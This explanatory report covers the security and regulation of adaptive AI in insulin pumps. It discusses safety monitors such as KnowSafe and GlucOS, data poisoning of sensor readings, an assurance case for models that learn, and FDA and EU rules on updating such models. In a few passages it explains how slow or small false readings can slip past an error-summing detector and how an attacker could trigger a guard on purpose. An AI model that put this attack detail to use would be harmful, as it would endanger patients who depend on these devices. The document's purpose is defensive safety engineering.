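Another safeguard checks each insulin dose before the pump delivers it and tries to predict whether it will cause harm. In a 2021 study, Zhou and colleagues built one that they call a context-aware monitor. Its rules combine glucose, insulin on board and the direction each is moving. One rule forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling while insulin on board is above a threshold and rising. The researchers used simulated faults to set the thresholds separately for each virtual patient.

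The monitor gave about two hours' warning on average. When it intervened, it prevented 54% of the dangerous episodes. The researchers kept the correction simple so that they could compare several monitors fairly. The correction stopped insulin if the monitor predicted low glucose, and gave a fixed maximum dose if it predicted high glucose. This makes false alarms dangerous, and the monitor's caused eight new dangerous episodes, while those of a competing monitor based on a decision tree caused 227.

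The context-aware monitor wrongly flagged no more than about 1% of individual readings, but it raised at least one false alarm in 10% to 12% of the 12-hour simulations that stayed safe. The rate per simulation is closer to what a sleeping user would experience.

Several of the same researchers later developed a more sophisticated guard, *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023). They designed it to run close to the pump, where it is harder to attack. One neural network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes and another over the next two hours. If either prediction enters a dangerous range, KnowSafe plans a gradual return to safe levels and calculates the doses needed.

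KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of the dangerous episodes in 6,545 simulations. Glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 44 of them and never below 54. KnowSafe intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% of 11,095 safe simulations but caused no new dangerous episodes.

| | GlucOS | Context-aware monitor | KnowSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Limits how far the model can run ahead of a safe controller | Replaces doses that break a safety rule | Plans a series of corrective doses |
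| Result in simulated attacks or faults | 78% of time in range, compared with zero without the limit | Prevented 54% of dangerous episodes | Prevented 92.8% of dangerous episodes |
| Unnecessary interventions | Not directly comparable: overruled the model 27% of the time for one user | In 10% to 12% of safe simulations | In 5.4% of safe simulations |

KnowSafe's results are the most impressive, but its tests were easier than everyday use. Researchers tested it, like the earlier monitor, on simulated nights with no meals or exercise, and they had trained it on the same kinds of faults they used in the tests. Real users eat and exercise, so they would probably get more false alarms.

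Both guards also assume that the sensor's readings are true, or that another system has already checked them. The KnowSafe researchers went further and tested what would happen if they weren't. They added a detector that predicts each reading from earlier ones and keeps a running total of the errors:

total = max(0, previous total + |reading − prediction| − b)

The detector subtracts an allowance b for ordinary error from each reading's deviation, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If, for example, the allowance were 5 mg/dL and the threshold 30, readings 15 too high would add 10 each time and set off the alarm at the fourth reading. Readings only 5 too high would never set it off, but they would add only 0.1 units of insulin to a dose if one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that attacks small enough to escape detection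 did not lead to unsafe glucose levels.

When the detector found larger attacks, KnowSafe used an estimate based on earlier trusted readings. It then prevented 88.7% of dangerous episodes overall, only slightly fewer than before. But the share of simulations in which glucose fell below 70 mg/dL, the more urgent danger, rose from 0.7% to 3.5%.

These tests didn't include a guard that keeps learning. In the 2021 study, thresholds fitted to each patient worked better than those fitted to a group, and Zhou and colleagues say that KnowSafe needs retraining when a patient's body changes. If a manufacturer retrains the guard on readings from the same sensor as the dosing model, a slow attack could poison both. A guard with fixed settings avoids this but becomes less accurate as the patient changes. Limits on how fast the guard can adapt would only slow the attack.

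### When a guard fires

A guard can reduce the dose, follow a simpler controller, use an estimate in place of the reading, stop treatment or hand control to the user. Stopping insulin is safe only for a short time, and only if the user has enough insulin still active from earlier doses, even though too little insulin usually takes days to kill and too much can kill within hours.

Suppose a false alarm stops background insulin of 1 unit an hour for two hours. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the user's glucose could end up 100 mg/dL higher than otherwise, for example 280 instead of 180. If nobody restarts the pump, the user could develop ketoacidosis. False blockage alarms have stopped Tandem Mobi pumps, so this danger is real. Venugopalan and colleagues concluded from their experience that neither stopping insulin nor simply alerting the user is always appropriate.

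An attacker could also trigger a guard on purpose. For example, false readings that fall unusually fast would make GlucOS stop insulin while the user's true glucose rose. A guard that instead returned to a modest background rate would give the attacker less power, but would protect less against a real overdose.

Handing control to users works only if they are awake and know what to do. Too many false alarms may lead them to ignore the warnings or switch them off. Five of the six people who tried GlucOS's warnings changed the settings, and the researchers concluded that users should be able to choose how often they receive warnings.

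A guard can have a high success rate and still intervene far too often. One system compared with KnowSafe prevented 85.4% of dangerous episodes, close to KnowSafe's 92.8%, but it intervened in 96.9% of the safe simulations and made 21.3% of them dangerous. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of the safe simulations, which would still mean about 20 unnecessary interventions a year if each simulation represented one night. Most users will never experience an attack, so the guard's response to false alarms may affect them more than its ability to stop attacks.

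A device with an adaptive model could respond more mildly by continuing to treat the user but not learning from the suspect readings. Two hours without insulin can cause harm, while excluding two hours of readings removes only about 1% of a week's data. A designer could therefore exclude readings from learning at the first sign of trouble and interrupt treatment only on stronger evidence. None of the three insulin studies tested this arrangement.

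A check on sensor readings would have to allow for unusual but genuine ones. Over 90 days, Bob's glucose fell faster than GlucOS expected about 1,600 times. The researchers reviewed one week with Bob and found that exercise had caused all five of the episodes lasting 30 minutes or more. A model that ignored such episodes would never learn how exercise affects him.

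## What evidence could justify trusting an adaptive health model

Manufacturers usually show that a device is safe by testing it on many cases and counting the failures. This works well for faults that occur by chance, but less well for an adaptive model, because an attacker can choose cases the tests left out and the model keeps changing after the tests end.

### What 3,000 successful tests can show

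Suppose a manufacturer runs an insulin model through 3,000 simulated days of ordinary life, and none of them ends with a dangerous dose. If the true chance of a dangerous dose on any one day is p, the chance of seeing none in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A good shortcut for this calculation is 3/n.

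A limit of 0.1% is not very reassuring for a popular product, because a rate just below it would mean almost 100 dangerous doses a day among 100,000 users. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the manufacturer would need about 3 million days without a failure. The days also have to be independent. A glucose monitor produces 3,000 readings in less than 11 days, but readings from one person are weak evidence about anybody else.

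The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the model gives a dangerous dose after a pattern of readings that occurs naturally on one day in a million. A random sample of 3,000 days has a 0.3% chance of including that pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can send it every day, so the 0.1% figure doesn't apply to the victim.

Adaptive models are also harder to test because they soon become different for each user, while an ordinary test examines only one version. Each test of how a model learns has to last as long as the learning does. If that is 30 days, 3,000 tests need 90,000 days of data, or nearly 250 years. A simulator can produce this data quickly, but a clinical trial would need 3,000 people for a month.

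Tests on patients are still valuable, and many AI devices reach the market without them. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, mostly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, but they may have differed in other ways, so trials might not have prevented the recalls.

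### An assurance case for a model that learns

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims that people can check separately. For an insulin model, the main claim might be that someone who controls the user's phone for two weeks can't cause severe low glucose during those weeks or afterwards. Because the claim specifies what the attacker controls, readers can see that it doesn't cover false signals at the sensor, which the manufacturer may have no protection against.

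The manufacturer would first have to show that the readings have a known origin. The best evidence would be a signature that the sensor attaches to each reading and the device checks before the model learns from it. Testers could then add, alter and replay readings at each point between the sensor and the model, and count how many reach the training data. The manufacturer should also record which readings contributed to each update, so that it can identify the affected updates if a data source later turns out to be compromised.

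Because a genuine sensor can be wrong, the case also needs a claim that adaptation can't change the model faster or further than stated limits. Limiting each update is not enough, because 15 increases of 5% more than double an estimate. The manufacturer also needs to limit the total change, for example to 25% from the last value a clinician confirmed.

Suppose one unit of insulin actually lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and poisoning has pushed the model's estimate down by the full 25%, to 37.5. At a glucose of 210 and a target of 110, the model calculates a dose of 100 / 37.5, or about 2.7 units, which lowers glucose to about 77. That is still safe. But at a glucose of 310, the dose is about 5.3 units, and glucose falls to a dangerous 43. The manufacturer would have to check the bound over the whole range of readings, and perhaps tighten it or limit large corrections separately.

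For a simple average, a proof like Kloft and Laskov's can show how fast the baseline will move. This is harder to prove for a neural network, because small changes to many internal values can add up to a large change in its output. One solution is for the device to run the model on a fixed set of cases after each update and reject the update if any dose has changed too much. This would give no guarantee for cases outside the set.

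The manufacturer should also test the model on poisoned data streams and keep measuring its doses for weeks after each attack stops. The attacks should include sudden jumps, slow drifts and sequences designed by someone who knows how the model learns. A hardware rig like the one Bird and colleagues built could show whether the false readings get through a real sensor.

These tests should report the worst result as well as the average. If an attack doubles the dose for one of 20 virtual patients and leaves the others unaffected, the average increase is only 5%. Even the worst result covers only the attacks the testers thought of, so it can't replace a proven bound.

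### Checking, reversing and reporting updates

Before an update takes effect, the manufacturer should check it against independent reference data. For a shared model, this means test data from people who did not contribute to its training, collected through devices that the same attacker could not have reached. The manufacturer should compare the new version with the original as well as with the previous version. If the check allows each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could all pass and together lower accuracy by ten points. A backdoor could still go undetected if the reference data doesn't contain its trigger.

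An update for one person is much harder to check. Four fingerstick tests a day give 56 independent results in two weeks. Even if the updated model predicted all 56 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 5%, by the same calculation as before. The device could also test the new settings on simulated patients, or run them alongside the old ones without letting them control doses, as Trio's developers did with their rewritten algorithm. Running the two versions together would reveal a sudden difference but might miss a slow drift.

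The manufacturer also has to be able to undo an update. A personal estimate may be only a few numbers, so old versions take up almost no storage. Choosing which one to restore is harder. If an attack began three months ago, last month's version is already poisoned, while a version from four months ago may no longer suit the patient. The device must also delete the false readings, or the restored model will learn from them again. Any setting that a user or clinician changed because of those readings needs a separate review. A realistic drill would involve poisoning a test device, restoring it and measuring how long its doses take to return to normal.

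A run-time guard such as GlucOS can limit the harm from a poisoned model. Evidence for trusting the guard would include proofs that its core code is correct, tests with a deliberately malicious model, and the rate of false alarms during exercise and illness. It should also include tests with false sensor readings, which the GlucOS paper excluded. If one update can change both the model and the guard, the guard is not independent protection.

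The last part of the case is incident reporting. Patients and doctors may not suspect poisoning, so the device should record the model version, the readings and the resulting doses in a log that malware on the phone can't alter. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring adaptive medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that FDA's adverse-event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, which is not a reportable event. If poisoning raised a user's mild low-glucose episodes from two to three a week, each one might still be too mild to report. The manufacturer would have to look for the change across many weeks or many users.

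### What FDA asks for

A manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission for each significant change to a medical device, but a predetermined change control plan lets it get permission in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) is the current guidance for AI devices. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

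Fibresolve, an AI system for diagnosing a form of lung scarring, was updated in this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers used each patient's data in only one part of the process, so no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Before release, they also had to confirm that the new version was not worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

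The December 2024 edition of FDA's guidance lists many questions for manufacturers. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the August 2025 text as covering the same main subjects, including separate test data, cybersecurity checks and criteria for returning to an earlier version. The table compares the 2024 questions with the claims in the assurance case.

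| Claim | What FDA asks manufacturers to explain | What FDA doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Readings have a known origin | How they keep data authentic and prevent malicious additions or deletions | Proof of origin for each reading |
| Adaptation is bounded | How often the model will change, and preferably the limits on automatic updates | How large a change is acceptable |
| The model withstands poisoning | Which difficult cases they will test | A test on poisoned data |
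| Independent data confirms each update | How they keep test data separate, and what results an update must achieve | How to check an update for one patient |
| Updates are reversible | Whether they have criteria or a plan for restoring an earlier version | How far back the stored versions must go |
| A guard limits harm | How they will check alarms and other critical safety features after an update | A separate guard on the model's output |
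| Incidents are reported | How they will track adverse events and diagnostic errors | How to recognise poisoning |

In this guidance, FDA comes closest to addressing poisoning when it asks about malicious changes to the manufacturer's training, tuning and test data. When a model learns on a user's phone, the user's readings are training data, so the question should apply to them too, but FDA doesn't discuss that case.

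FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that the guidance is not binding and that a change control plan is optional. But a manufacturer with an authorised plan must follow it. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and withhold the update.

### Automatic updates and updates for one patient

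A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, including continuous learning, and changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients. FDA asks the manufacturer to state which kind it intends and what local conditions would justify a local change. FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates, but notes that they are more complex and urges manufacturers to discuss them early.

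In *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, a 2024 presentation, Jessica Paulsen of the FDA listed what the agency would probably consider for adaptive algorithms, including how specific the planned changes could be, limits on automatic updates, monitoring after release, and a duty to notify people if the device stopped working as the plan intended.

FDA wants each planned change to be specific enough to test. This is difficult for personal models because the next value depends on readings that don't exist yet, so the manufacturer can't state it in advance. The manufacturer can instead ask FDA to review the learning rule, the bound and the automatic test that every new value must pass.

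FDA's hypothetical examples don't show whether this would be enough, because in all of them the manufacturer develops and tests the changes itself. In the closest example, the manufacturer of a model that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition at particular sites, and checks the new version against patients' outcomes before releasing it. In a variation on this example, the manufacturer has to judge the results by a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it needs a new application. That kind of review would take too long for an insulin system that updates every three days.

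*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes an authorised change control plan as "not blanket permission for autonomous learning". An adaptive device can also reach patients without such a plan. FDA cleared Omnipod 5 in January 2022, almost a year before Congress wrote these plans into law. If a device's adaptation is part of the design that FDA originally reviewed, each new basal rate is normal operation and not a change to the device.

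### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

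The public descriptions of those plans were often incomplete, so patients and doctors could not always find out how a device might change. Ninety per cent listed the planned changes, 83% described how the manufacturer would make and test them, and 72% included an assessment of their effects. About a quarter gave no plan for notifying users.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher figure for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies used different samples, so the difference doesn't show that use of the plans changed. More than half of the 28 plans were for radiology devices, which usually analyse images and don't learn from one wearer over time. Only 54.2% of the 168 public summaries mentioned cybersecurity, although manufacturers may have addressed it in documents that FDA did not publish.

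None of these figures is a count of adaptive devices. A plan may cover only a yearly manual retraining, and a device can adapt without a plan, as Omnipod 5 does. According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock their AI models once the models are on the market.

### Other US rules

Many connected health devices must also meet a legal cybersecurity requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the requirement covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their manufacturers must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and a plan for addressing weaknesses discovered after release. FDA published its current cybersecurity guidance in February 2026.

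These rules support the claim that readings have a known origin, since an attacker who can't get into the system can't alter its data. They help less with faked steps or faulty sensors, which involve no intrusion.

FDA named data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat to AI devices in its January 2025 draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their life. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the draft also covers monitoring for data drift, meaning changes in the data a model receives after release. The draft is not yet in force. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027.

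Wellness products are mostly outside these rules. US law doesn't treat software as a medical device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA updated its guidance on wellness products in January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service describes the agency's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory". A sleep or fitness coach can therefore learn from its users' readings without FDA reviewing any part of an assurance case. The exemption doesn't make the coach's data any more reliable if another app then uses it for a medical purpose.

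By June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, including those that give medical advice. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

FDA's powers over products already on sale are also in dispute. Some critics say laws written for unchanging devices don't suit AI, while others think the existing powers are flexible enough. Congress has told FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service.

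### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires companies that provide high-risk AI to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data (poisoning). It also covers inputs designed to make a model fail (evasion). It doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how much manipulation a model has to withstand.

For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, the article also requires the company to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An insulin system that learns from the doses it has delivered, as Omnipod 5 does, could create such a feedback loop after receiving false readings.

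Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside assessor. Automated insulin systems need this approval, but most wellness apps don't. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

The EU AI Act has an equivalent of the US change control plan. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the company described the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. EU medical-device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different standards.

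### Should a model be frozen after approval?

A frozen model is easier to trust because patients receive the version the regulator reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that a model that keeps learning could diverge from that version and become less safe or effective. Freezing prevents this divergence and stops false readings on a user's phone from changing the model. It also keeps the original test results relevant, since every user has the same version.

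Freezing a model doesn't prevent evasion, however, as Bird and colleagues' attack on OpenAPS showed. A frozen model can also contain a backdoor from its original training. Recalls of AI devices, most of which were presumably locked, also show that a model can be wrong even if it doesn't change.

Others would restrict high-stakes decisions to interpretable models, whose reasoning a person can follow. Abtahi and colleagues question whether opaque models are suitable for such decisions. Interpretability makes some of the evidence for trusting a model easier to produce. If a user's estimated insulin sensitivity falls from 50 to 33 in a week, a clinician can see the change and ask why. The same change would be much harder to notice if it were spread across thousands of values in a neural network.

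Interpretable models can still be poisoned. False readings can shift even a watch's 30-night average, which is about as simple as a model can be. Interpretability helps people find and limit the damage when they check the model.

The case for adaptive models is that patients change. Suppose a fixed model uses an estimate that one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, but after the user loses weight, a unit lowers it by 80. At a glucose of 210 and a target of 110, the model still gives 2 units. Glucose then falls by 160, to a dangerous 50, even though every reading was accurate. For similar reasons, Leung and colleagues recommend retraining fixed models when necessary.

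A manufacturer could keep the model frozen between releases and send each new version for review. IMDRF (2025), a forum of medical-device regulators from several countries, warns that traditional review can delay patients' access to important software updates. Dabek and colleagues likewise say the low use of change control plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices. These arguments are strongest for improvements to a shared model. Even a fast review could not keep up with one person's changing need for insulin.

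Whether to lock a model or let it adapt depends on how much patients lose when it stops updating. Apple's blood pressure feature can stay locked for years without much harm, because the relation between a pulse signal and blood pressure changes slowly across the whole population. An insulin dose has to change with the patient's needs. Those needs are certain to change, whereas nobody has publicly documented a malicious poisoning attack on an insulin user. Locking every part of an insulin model would therefore guard against a possible harm but cause a common one.

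A designer can also freeze most of the system and let only a few personal values adapt. The prediction model, the guard and the learning rule would stay as the regulator reviewed them, while the device's estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity could change within set limits. If the estimate reached a limit, the device would keep using that value and prompt a clinician to confirm any further change.

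With a limit of 25%, a child whose insulin needs doubled during puberty would reach the limit twice, and an attacker trying to double the dose would have to get past the same two checks. For those checks to be useful, the clinician would need evidence that the attacker couldn't alter, such as a few days of fingerstick results read from the meter's own screen.
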